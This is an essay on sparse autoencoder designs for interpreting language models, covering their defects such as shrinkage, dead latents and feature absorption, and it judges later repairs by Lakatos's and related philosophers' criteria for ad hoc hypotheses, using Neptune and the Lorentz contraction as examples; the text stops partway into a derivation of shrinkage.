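# Sparse autoencoder variants and Lakatos's test for ad hoc repairs

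## How sparse autoencoders work and how they fail

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few parts that a person can interpret. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by taking its computation apart. SAEs came into wide use on language models in late 2023, and their defects soon became apparent. Researchers responded with a series of modified designs and offered evidence that each was an improvement. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos judged repairs to scientific theories by whether they predicted something new that later turned out to be true or only removed a known defect. The same test can be applied to these designs.

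### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. Some SAEs work on the vectors inside an MLP layer, a block of artificial neurons that transforms each token's vector separately. Others work on the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network on any input.

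Researchers can inspect a language model's internals, but that access has not been enough to understand them, because single neurons rarely have one stable meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

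According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a property of the text, such as "written in French", as a direction in activation space, and the strength of the property on a given token is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. The properties a model represents are called its features. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others, and a reading along one feature's direction picks up interference from the features that overlap with it. Superposition can still work if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present on any one token, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

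*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest case of superposition, two features sharing one dimension, to show how much recovering the features depends on the readout. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. A readout that ends in a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, recovers both features almost perfectly once they are rare enough.

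Both hypotheses are open to doubt in their general form. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition because, as Shi and colleagues note, they also arise when feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. The same survey describes representations of days, months and years that lie on circles in two dimensions, which no single direction can capture.

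If superposition holds, principal component analysis and its relatives can't find all the features, because they return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. Researchers therefore wanted an overcomplete dictionary, a list of more candidate directions than the activation vector has entries. Many different combinations of these directions can add up to the same activation, so researchers narrow the choice by requiring nearly all the coefficients to be zero.

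Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron MLP layer of a one-layer language model. They had first tried to train language models without superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They also tried classical dictionary-learning algorithms, which solve for the coefficients by repeated optimisation, and gave them up for two reasons. SAEs handle very large datasets more easily, and the classical algorithms might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot read. An SAE is less likely to do this because its encoder has much the same form as the model's own MLP layers. This argument is plausible, but researchers who took it up in 2024 left its empirical test open.

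### The original design

The SAE of 2023 has two parts. Write $x$ for an activation vector, $z$ for the list of latents and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each latent, the basic unit of an SAE, uses one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ as a detector. The SAE takes the dot product of this row and the input, then adds a bias. The ReLU keeps the result as the latent's activation if it is positive and sets it to zero otherwise. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent also has a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in activation space. The SAE multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds the results. To centre the input, the SAE subtracts the vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ before encoding and adds it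 back after decoding.

Many papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, call latents "features". It helps to keep the two words separate, because a latent is something the SAE has learned, while a feature is something the language model is supposed to represent. An SAE is meant to test whether the two match.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower this loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

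$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, measures how far the output is from the input. Minimizing this error alone would be of little use, since a network with more latents than input dimensions can copy its input without separating it into features. The L1 penalty, $\lVert z \rVert_1$, is the sum of all latent activations, so it discourages latents from activating. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a larger $\lambda$ silences more latents and loses more information, while a smaller one gives a more accurate reconstruction but leaves many latents active, which makes them harder to interpret.

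Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, and they use the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations, as a substitute. The count changes in jumps, so it has no slope for gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network in small steps, to follow. The sum does have a slope, but it can change when the count doesn't. For example, if two latents are active on an input, with activations 3 and 1, the count is 2 and the L1 penalty is 4. Halving both activations lowers the penalty to 2 but leaves the count unchanged.

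Training could shrink all the activations and lengthen the decoder columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder column at length one.

### How researchers compare designs

An SAE's loss is a poor guide to its quality. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an SAE was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. They instead read through latents by hand, checked how often latents fired, measured reconstruction error, and ran toy models whose features they had chosen themselves. SAEs are hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of a language model's features to check the results against. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning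 for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, partly avoided this problem by using models trained on chess and Othello games, where a researcher can write down in advance properties such as "there is a knight on f3". For ordinary language models, the field relies on indirect measures.

Sparsity has the simplest of them. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. For the quality of the copy, a common measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

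$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returns the mean scores 0.

Explained variance counts all variation in the activations equally, whether or not the language model uses it. Loss recovered instead measures how the SAE's errors affect the model's predictions. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) replaced the original activation in the running model with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. A score of 100% means no damage, and 0% means as much damage as replacing the activation with zeros. In the residual stream, zeros do so much damage that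 a high score is easy to get. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported a loss recovered of 98.2% for an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4, yet with the reconstruction in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

Fidelity and sparsity trade off against each other, so a score for only one of them is not very informative. Researchers therefore train the same design several times with different values of $\lambda$, or of whatever setting controls sparsity, and plot each SAE as a point with L0 on one axis and explained variance or loss recovered on the other. The points trace a curve, and one design beats another if it reconstructs better at every L0. Nearly every claim of improvement since 2023 relies at least partly on such a plot.

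The comparison needs matched conditions, because a wider dictionary reconstructs more easily and some designs take more computation to train. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' gated design needs up to 50% more computation per training step, so they gave the ordinary SAEs in their comparison 50% more latents. Even when the comparison is fair, a better curve has limited meaning. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but would reveal no structure.

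Two other measures relate more directly to interpretability. In automated interpretability scoring, a language model reads examples on which a latent fires and writes a description of it. The score is how accurately a model can predict the latent's firing from that description alone. In sparse probing, researchers pick the few latents that best indicate a known concept, train a linear classifier on only those latents, and measure how well it detects the concept. Researchers disagree about how far to trust either score.

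### Three defects

**Shrinkage** is the systematic underestimation of latent activations. It occurs in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty because the penalty depends on how large an activation is as well as whether it is present. The resulting reconstructions are too small, even when a perfect reconstruction is possible.

**Dead latents** are latents that never or almost never fire. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and they cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Dead latents waste computing power, and *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that they tend to stay dead because a latent that doesn't fire receives no gradient on its encoder weights.

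**Feature absorption**, which is harder to see, happens when a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent has taken over, so the SAE needs one fewer active latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model that seemed to stand for "starts with S" but did not fire on the word "short". In that case, a latent for "short" itself also carried the information about the first letter.

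Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a wide SAE divides one concept among several latents. Chanin and colleagues give the example of an SAE with one latent for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". Someone reading through the latents can find both and combine them. An absorbed latent looks sound on inspection, and the cases it misses follow no pattern that a reader would guess. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the width or sparsity did not eliminate it.

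### The variants in order of publication

Dates matter for Lakatos's test because a designer cannot tailor a repair to a defect that nobody has described. Researchers knew about shrinkage and dead latents early. Bricken and colleagues were already resetting dead latents during training in October 2023, and Wright and Sharkey had written about shrinkage before Rajamanoharan and colleagues built the gated SAE to remove it in April 2024. Gao and colleagues followed with the TopK design in June, and Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE in *Jumping Ahead* in July. Absorption got its name only in September 2024, after all three designs had appeared, so their inventors did not plan whatever effects the designs have on it.

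Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, came after that date and were designed to reduce absorption. They were also designed to reduce composite latents, where one latent stands for two separate properties that often occur together. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on the Matryoshka design, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses a different complaint, that an ordinary SAE needs two latents for a pair of opposites.

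| Date | Design | Main change | Defect it was meant to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | The original design | Polysemantic neurons |
| April 2024 | Gated SAE | One encoder path switches latents on, another sets their size; only the switching path pays the L1 penalty | Shrinkage |
| 2024 | End-to-end SAE | Training targets the language model's output instead of the activation | Latents wasted on variation that hardly affects the output |
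| June 2024 | TopK SAE | Keeps the *k* largest latents on each input, without an L1 penalty; an extra loss trains dead latents | Dead latents, shrinkage, indirect control of L0 |
| July 2024 | JumpReLU SAE | A learned threshold for each latent; the penalty counts active latents | Shrinkage and other side effects of the L1 penalty |
| Mid-2024 | *p*-annealing | The penalty moves from L1 towards a count during training | Shrinkage |
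| September 2024 | No new design | Chanin and colleagues name feature absorption | |
| 2024 | BatchTopK SAE | Keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs | The same number of active latents on simple and complex inputs |
| 2025 | Matryoshka SAE | Nested portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input alone | Absorption, splitting, composite latents |
| December 2025 | Distilled Matryoshka SAE | Distillation applied to the Matryoshka design | Redundant and absorbed latents |
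| May 2026 | Sign-aware gated SAE | One latent can serve two opposite properties | Separate latents for opposites |

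## When a repair counts as ad hoc

Removing a known defect from an SAE is useful, but it is weak evidence that researchers understand what the method finds if they may change the method in any way they like, because they can then remove almost any defect. Philosophers of science call a repair ad hoc, Latin for "to this", when they think it solves a problem too easily. They disagree about what counts as too easy, and the same repair is sometimes ad hoc by one criterion but not by another.

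### Lakatos's test

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a philosopher at the London School of Economics (*Imre Lakatos*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). He started from the work of Karl Popper, who held that scientists should say in advance which observations would make them give up a theory. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Lakatos pointed out that no observation can force anyone to give up a theory. A prediction about a planet's position depends on the law of gravitation, but also on assumptions about nearby bodies and how the telescope works. When the prediction fails, an astronomer can always blame one of those assumptions, and astronomers have often been right to do so. Lakatos therefore allowed scientists to protect their theories, but he set standards for the changes they make in doing so. These standards developed a suggestion of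 Popper's.

The vocabulary comes from an earlier paper, Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), which describes science as a competition between research programmes. Each programme is a series of theories that share a **hard core** of claims its supporters have decided not to give up. Around the core lies a **protective belt** of auxiliary hypotheses, which they adjust or replace when a prediction fails. The programme also has a **positive heuristic**, a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt. Newton's hard core was his mechanics and his law of gravitation. He first worked with a single point-like planet and a fixed, point-like sun. He then let both bodies move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, gave the bodies size, made them spin and let the planets pull on each other. He made the early changes to deal with theoretical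 difficulties he foresaw, and looked anxiously at the data only when he reached the forces between planets.

Lakatos illustrated the protective belt with an invented story. A planet strays slightly from the orbit that Newton's theory predicts. A Newtonian suggests that a small, unseen planet is pulling on it, calculates where that planet must be, and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. When the telescope shows nothing, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, and he sends a satellite to detect the cloud. When the satellite detects nothing either, he questions the theory behind its instruments. He never doubts Newton's law. Lakatos counted this as good science, provided that some of the conjectures eventually come true, because each one gives astronomers something new to look for. A Newtonian who said that all bodies obey Newton's laws except seventeen awkward ones would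 also have removed the contradiction, but he would have predicted less. Lakatos tolerated such a list as a record of unsolved problems but did not count it as a solution.

The 1970 essay turns this into a definition for a series of theories $T_1, T_2, T_3, \dots$ in which each theory modifies the one before it to accommodate an anomaly and keeps at least its unrefuted content. The series is **theoretically progressive** if each new theory predicts some "novel, hitherto unexpected fact", and **empirically progressive** if some of these predictions also come true. Lakatos called a series progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it does not. In his view, scientists have explained a fact "only if a new fact is also explained with it". Another instance of a familiar pattern does not count as a new fact. Someone who knows that swan A is white gains nothing new by conjecturing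 that all swans are white and then finding that swan B is white too. The earlier paper requires each step to bring new content but allows confirmation to come only now and then.

It is hard to define exactly when one theory has more content than another. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, discusses an argument that the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum published against Popper in 1976. Astronomers in the early nineteenth century believed there were seven planets. Their theory implied that there was no eighth, so when they added one, the new theory contradicted the old one and could not keep all of its consequences. Worrall accepts the argument and looks for a looser comparison. According to Galileo, a body dropped from a tower falls with constant acceleration. According to Newton, the acceleration grows as the body gets closer to the centre of the Earth, but by too little for anyone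 to observe. Newton's theory therefore contradicts Galileo's law but implies a substitute that no observer could tell from it, and it covers much else besides. On this reading, a modified theory has excess content when it has testable consequences its predecessor lacked and reproduces, within the limits of observation, what its predecessor got right.

Lakatos used "ad hoc" for three different failings, which he told apart by subscripts:

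- **Ad hoc$_1$, or empty.** The modified theory has no excess content. It predicts nothing that its predecessor did not.
- **Ad hoc$_2$, or uncorroborated.** The modified theory predicts novel facts, but none of these predictions has come true.
- **Ad hoc$_3$, or disconnected.** The modified theory predicts novel facts and some of them come true, but the change has nothing to do with the programme's positive heuristic. Scientists have patched it on.

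The plain names are not Lakatos's, but they are easier to keep apart than the numbers. His note on uncorroborated repairs describes predictions that "completely failed", which leaves open whether the class includes repairs whose predictions nobody has tested. Carrier, in *On Novel Facts* (1988), includes them and adds that a repair can leave the class when somebody does the experiment. That reading suits SAE research, where designers often leave the consequences of a diagnosis for others to test.

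Disconnected repairs are the hardest to identify. Lakatos gave Max Planck's radiation formula of 1900 as an example, and thought much of social psychology consisted of little else. He drew on the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had observed that better measurement makes a physical theory harder to confirm but usually makes a psychological theory easier to confirm. Psychologists tended to predict only that two groups would differ, and with enough data some difference nearly always appears. Predicting that a new SAE's curve of fidelity against sparsity will lie somewhere above the old one's is similarly loose, because a gain of any size from any cause would satisfy it.

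In SAE research, the closest thing to a hard core is the linear representation hypothesis, together with the belief that features are sparse enough for a dictionary to recover them. The protective belt includes the L1 penalty, the encoder's form, the dictionary's width and the quality metrics. Since 2023, researchers have responded to nearly every defect by changing something in the belt. Lakatos's standards allow this as long as the changes lead to new predictions.

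### What makes a fact novel

The phrase "hitherto unexpected" suggests a fact that nobody knew about, and Lakatos often wrote as if he meant that. But he also said in a footnote that he used "prediction" to include deriving facts already known, and in one place he defined novel facts as those that the earlier theory makes improbable or rules out. The philosophers who took up his work argued for years about which of these he should have said, and Carrier reviews that debate.

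The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts a little with each orbit, by more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. If a theory is supported only by facts that were unknown when it was proposed, Mercury's orbit doesn't support Einstein's theory, which seems wrong. But if a theory is supported by any fact it reproduces, it gets support even from facts its author built into it, which also seems wrong.

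In 1973 Elie Zahar suggested a solution, which was to count a fact as novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem the hypothesis was built to solve. John Worrall put the rule more briefly in 1978: "one can't use the same fact twice", once to construct a theory and again to support it. Facts that meet this condition are called use-novel. On Zahar's account, Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's theory even though the orbit was already known, because Einstein had not set out to explain it. By this rule, the disappearance of shrinkage is poor evidence for the gated SAE, because its inventors designed it to remove shrinkage. Any effect of the design on feature absorption would be much better evidence, because nobody had named absorption when they designed it.

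Alan Musgrave replied that this makes evidence depend on biography, since two scientists who reached the same theory by different routes would have different evidence for it. Carrier adds that historians often cannot establish the route. Some trace Antoine Lavoisier's theory of combustion to his interest in the gas released when metal is extracted from ore, while the traditional view is that he was trying to explain why metals gain weight when heated. On the first history, the weight gain supports his theory and the release of gas does not. On the second, the reverse is true. The evidence for his theory would therefore change whenever historians revised their account of how he reached it.

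In 1982 Michael Gardner proposed a simpler rule, that a fact is novel for a theory if the person who constructed the theory did not know it at the time. Carrier finds this no easier to apply, since others usually have to rely on the scientist's own account of what he knew. The rule also rewards ignorance, because if two people propose the same hypothesis on the same evidence, the one who knew fewer relevant facts ends up with the better-supported theory.

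Worrall and Zahar later moved away from biography and asked whether the fact was needed to construct the theory, as it is when a scientist uses a measurement to set an adjustable number in an equation. Carrier grants that the rule is clear in such cases, but objects that they are rare in the history of science and that the rule gives little guidance on the rest. SAE research is unusual because its designs have many adjustable numbers. Researchers choose the sparsity coefficient, the width and the learning rate by training many SAEs and comparing them. If they also chose the design by comparing curves of fidelity against sparsity, those curves cannot count again as evidence for the design.

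Musgrave's own proposal leaves the scientist out. He held that a theory gains support from any fact that it explains and its best rival does not, whether or not the fact was already known. Worrall pointed out that, by this rule, if neither of two theories explains an observation and the supporters of one hurriedly add it to their theory as an extra assumption, that theory gains support just because they added it first.

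Carrier keeps Musgrave's comparison with a rival theory and adds a condition to block this trick. A hypothesis acceptably explains a fact only if it also explains at least one other, independent fact that the rival gets wrong or does not cover. The second fact may be old, and the scientist may have had it in mind all along.

Carrier therefore has to say what a single fact is, and he defines it as a regular relation between two measurable quantities. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, is one fact. Evangelista Torricelli's idea that the air has weight and presses on everything beneath it explained three: suction pumps cannot raise water more than about ten metres, a denser liquid rises less far, and any liquid rises less far on a mountain, where there is less air above. Repeating the experiment on a second mountain would make the third relation more certain without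 adding a fourth. When James Clerk Maxwell changed his model of gas molecules from hard spheres to centres of force, the change explained only why the viscosity of a gas is proportional to its temperature, so Carrier calls that repair ad hoc.

The same reasoning applies to an SAE that reconstructs better at a given L0. Showing the same improvement at another layer or in another language model makes the result more reliable but does not add a second fact.

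Carrier also has to define a single hypothesis, because otherwise a scientist could join two unrelated repairs with an "and" and claim to have explained two things at once. He defines it as the smallest set of claims from which a testable relation follows. If two separate assumptions each deal with a different anomaly, they are two hypotheses, and each must explain a second fact of its own. He admits that applying this definition takes a good deal of judgement. The definition matters for the TopK SAE, which combines a new rule for choosing active latents with an extra loss that revives dead ones.

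Carrier's criterion can conflict with Zahar's rule against using a fact twice. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, were designed to reduce both absorption and composite latents. If one hypothesis about the cause of these defects explains both, Carrier would give it credit for explaining the pair, while Zahar would give it none because both defects were part of the problem from the start. Zahar's rule guards better against fitting a method to known defects, but Carrier's criterion recognises the achievement of tracing two known defects to one cause.

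### Repairs without a diagnosis

All these criteria count a repair as ad hoc when it has too little evidence or testable content. Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, thinks this approach was mistaken from the start, and that people who call a repair ad hoc are complaining that it explains nothing.

His main example is the theory that all bread nourishes. In August 1951 at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. One could save the theory by saying that all bread nourishes except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951. This is true and removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why that bread was different. Another repair would be to say that the bread contained ergot, that ergot is a poison, and that bread containing poison does not nourish. This also removes the contradiction, and it explains why the bread was harmful.

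Smid calls a solution ad hoc if it fails to diagnose the problem or lacks a good explanation, and if it is reasonable to ask for these things. A diagnosis is an account of how the problem arose, while the explanation covers why the proposed remedy works. "The bread contained ergot" is a diagnosis, but it explains little to someone who doesn't know that ergot is a poison.

Smid argues that testability and confirmation do not settle whether a hypothesis is ad hoc. A parapsychologist who says that sceptical observers disturb psychic powers can cite many failures in front of sceptics as confirmation, but his hypothesis is still ad hoc. Physicists currently have no way to test string theory, yet Smid knows of nobody who calls it ad hoc for that reason.

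A researcher could deal with shrinkage in an SAE by multiplying all the latent activations by whatever constant gives the best reconstruction. This would bring the outputs closer to the right size without explaining why they had been too small. Tracing shrinkage to the L1 penalty explains the problem and suggests a remedy, which is to stop penalising the size of the activations.

The weakest part of Smid's definition is its requirement that the demand for an explanation be reasonable, since he says he has no theory of when it is. He also leaves the quality of an explanation to other accounts, so a fluent story about why a new SAE works might pass if readers found it satisfying. Lakatos's demand for further consequences is a good check on such stories, because a true diagnosis will normally imply something about other cases that researchers can test. The two accounts therefore depend on each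 other more than Smid's criticism of the older tradition suggests, though they can still classify the same repair differently, as they do in physics.

### Neptune and the shrinking interferometer

In the early nineteenth century, Uranus was deviating from its calculated orbit. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an eighth planet was pulling on it. As Worrall stresses, they introduced the planet specifically to solve this problem, so a repair is not ad hoc in any bad sense merely because someone made it to fix a problem. Their revised theory also implied the existence of a new planet with roughly a certain mass and orbit, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846.

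The other repair was to the ether theory of light. Physicists in the late nineteenth century believed that light travels at a fixed speed $c$ through a medium called the ether. The Earth would be moving through the ether at some speed $v$, so a beam sent along the Earth's direction of motion and back should take longer than one that covers the same distance crosswise. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the difference with an interferometer, an instrument that splits a beam, sends the halves down two perpendicular arms and recombines them. They found no difference. To explain this, Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald independently proposed that bodies contract in their direction of motion by the factor $\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$.

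Some algebra shows what the proposal implies. Let the arms have lengths $l_1$ and $l_2$ when at rest in the ether, with the first pointing along the Earth's motion. Without contraction, the two return journeys take

$$t_1 = \frac{2 l_1}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{1 - v^2/c^2}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{2 l_2}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

If the first arm contracts, $l_1$ becomes $l_1\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}$, and the difference between the two times is

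$$\Delta t = \frac{2(l_1 - l_2)}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}.$$

When the arms are equally long, this is zero for any $v$, which is what Michelson and Morley had found. When the arms are unequal, the difference depends on $v$, so it should vary as the Earth's speed through the ether changes over the year. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this effect in the early 1930s with arms of unequal length and did not find it.

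Popper had used the contraction hypothesis as a standard example of a repair with no new testable consequences. The formula shows that he was wrong, as Grünbaum pointed out. The criteria give these verdicts on the two cases:

| Criterion | Neptune | Contraction |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Not ad hoc: implies a new planet | Not ad hoc: implies an effect with unequal arms |
| Uncorroborated | Ad hoc until 1846, not since | Ad hoc: the effect did not appear |
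| Disconnected | Not ad hoc: one more body under the same law | In dispute |
| Same fact used twice | Uranus gives no support, the sighting does | In dispute |
| Fact unknown to the author | The sighting gives support | The Michelson–Morley result gives none |
| Second independent fact | Present and confirmed | Predicted, but false |
| No diagnosis or explanation | Not ad hoc, even before 1846 | Ad hoc: a diagnosis without a good explanation |

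The disputes in the third and fourth rows are about where the contraction came from. Zahar held that Lorentz could derive it from a more basic assumption, that the forces between molecules behave like electromagnetic forces when a body moves through the ether. Since that assumption had not come from Michelson's experiment, Zahar concluded that the contraction was part of Lorentz's programme and that the experiment supported it. Kenneth Schaffner agreed about the derivation but thought the assumption about molecular forces was itself ad hoc. Carrier takes their disagreement as a sign that nobody can apply this kind of criterion reliably. He also cites a disagreement over the heuristic of Ptolemy's astronomy, which Worrall judged weak because its supporters had to wait for anomalies to turn up, and Musgrave judged strong because it almost gave them a recipe for dealing with the anomalies.

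The more important disagreement is about what was wrong with the contraction hypothesis. Carrier finds no fault with it as a repair, because it predicted how the time difference would depend on the Earth's speed and on the lengths of the arms. Kennedy and Thorndike did not find the predicted effect, but if they had, the hypothesis would have been acceptable.

Smid thinks it would still have been ad hoc. The contraction explained how the null result came about, but physicists had no good reason to believe that bodies contract. Lorentz called the assumption about molecular forces bold, and conceded at one point that there was really no reason to make it. Smid cites the historian Gerald Holton, who says that no scientist of the time seems to have thought further experimental evidence would make the hypothesis less ad hoc. Holton also counted eleven additional hypotheses in the paper where Lorentz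 tried to justify it. If Holton is right about what scientists thought, they were applying a standard that Lakatos's first two senses of "ad hoc" leave out.

Until Neptune was observed, the criteria disagreed in the opposite direction about the hypothesis that it existed. The hypothesis made a prediction that had not yet been confirmed, so it was uncorroborated in Carrier's broad sense. But it was never ad hoc in Smid's sense, because astronomers understood how an extra planet would disturb Uranus, and Newton's law of gravitation already had a long record of success.

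I would keep both standards despite these cases. A theory can fail one and pass the other, and depending on which it fails, it needs a new experiment or a better account of the mechanism. Passing also does not show that a repair was the right one. Carrier notes that if Lorentz's supporters add a second assumption, that moving clocks run slow, their theory agrees with the Kennedy–Thorndike result and also predicts a new effect on the frequency of light, so it is not empty either. He concludes that physicists must have had other grounds for preferring Einstein, and suggests that Einstein explained the widest range of phenomena from the fewest basic assumptions.

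### Can an instrument be ad hoc?

Someone who builds SAEs may think Lakatos's test is irrelevant, because an SAE is a tool for looking inside a language model. A clearer lens isn't ad hoc just because its maker predicted nothing. On this view, if a gated SAE reconstructs activations more accurately than an ordinary one with the same number of active latents, it is a better tool, and its makers don't need to claim anything more.

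The objection is right about part of what designers do. A typical paper on a new SAE changes the training procedure, for example by using a different penalty or keeping only the largest latents. It usually also offers a diagnosis of why the earlier design went wrong, and it often makes a claim about representations, such as that the new latents correspond more closely to the language model's own features. The training change can serve a purpose well or badly, but it can't be ad hoc in Lakatos's sense, because it is neither true nor false and has no content that could go beyond an earlier theory's or be corroborated. The diagnosis and the claim about representations are true or false, and further claims follow from them.

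Lakatos thought that relying on an instrument means relying on a theory of how it works. Galileo's reports of mountains on the Moon and spots on the Sun depended on his telescope and on the optical theory of the telescope, and his contemporaries questioned both. The same idea appears in Lakatos's story of the invented planet, where the astronomer builds a new instrument at almost every step. If the instrument finds the planet in the predicted place, Lakatos counts this as a success for both Newton's programme and the theory of the instrument.

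Lakatos's account of the chemist William Prout comes closer to the situation with SAEs. Prout proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, taking hydrogen as one. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5. Prout's supporters answered that the samples were impure and worked on better methods of purification. Each new method was a better tool, but its users also claimed that it produced a pure element. That claim was false for chlorine, however carefully the chemists worked. They had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements, but chlorine is a mixture of two forms that behave alike in chemical reactions, so only physical methods can separate them.

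A researcher who trains an improved SAE may claim that its latents are the model's features. Better reconstruction does not establish this, just as a better purification procedure did not establish that a chemist's chlorine was pure.

This answers the general form of the objection, but it has limits. Some designers claim only that their SAE gives a better trade-off between fidelity and sparsity. Then there is no theory to test, and it would be unfair to call the work ad hoc, because it is engineering and should be judged by whether it helps. Smid's third condition leads to the same conclusion, since someone who wants an SAE only to flag abusive text may have no reason to ask why it works.

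Other papers only imply the claim about representations, by using words such as "interpretable" or by routinely calling latents features. A critic who spells out the claim may attribute to the designers a stronger thesis than they held, so it is safer to rely on what they said.

Confirming the diagnosis also does not test the hard core's claim about representations. If the L1 penalty causes shrinkage, a heavier penalty should cause more of it, and shrinkage should appear in toy models whose true activations are known. Experiments can check both predictions, but both concern how SAEs learn, and they could be true even if language models had no sparse features to find.

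The claim about representations is harder to test. The owner of a telescope can check it by pointing it at a distant building and then walking over to look. Researchers cannot check an ordinary language model's features this way, and measures such as automated interpretability scores also rest on assumptions. So the reply works well for diagnoses but much less well for claims about what language models represent, which are the claims that first made SAEs interesting.

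### Four questions for each design

Four questions put these criteria into a form that a reader can apply to a particular SAE design.

1. **Which anomaly did the designers already know about?** The answer fixes what cannot count as a novel success. Publication dates settle it in some cases. In others one has to look at which measures the designers used to choose between versions, since a measure that guided the design has already done its work.

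2. **What diagnosis did they offer?** A diagnosis says why the earlier design produced the anomaly, and it should make clear why the proposed change removes it. If the designers gave none, the repair may still be useful, but it is ad hoc in Smid's sense wherever an explanation is a fair thing to ask for.

3. **What else follows?** This is the question about excess content. The consequence must be something that the earlier design gave no reason to expect, and it must concern a different relation from the one the designers set out to improve. A better curve on a second language model does not qualify. It also matters whether the new design keeps what the old one did well, since Lakatos required a successor to preserve the unrefuted content of its predecessor.

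4. **Did anyone test it, and with what result?** A consequence may have come true, failed, or gone untested. Only the first of these makes the repair progressive in Lakatos's full sense, and it counts for more if the designers did not use the result in building the SAE. An untested consequence leaves the repair uncorroborated for the time being, as Neptune was before 1846.

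## Gated SAEs and shrinkage

Shrinkage is the best-understood defect of the original SAE, because its size can be predicted with a few lines of algebra. Researchers published two repairs in the first four months of 2024. One corrects the activations of a trained SAE. The other, the gated SAE, changes the encoder and the loss to prevent shrinkage. The first repair is a useful control for the second, because if the gated SAE only removed shrinkage, correcting the activations after training should work just as well.

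### Why the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Take an SAE with one latent whose decoder direction lines up exactly with a feature. On some input the feature has strength $c$ and the latent has activation $a$. The original loss becomes

$$(a - c)^2 + \lambda a.$$

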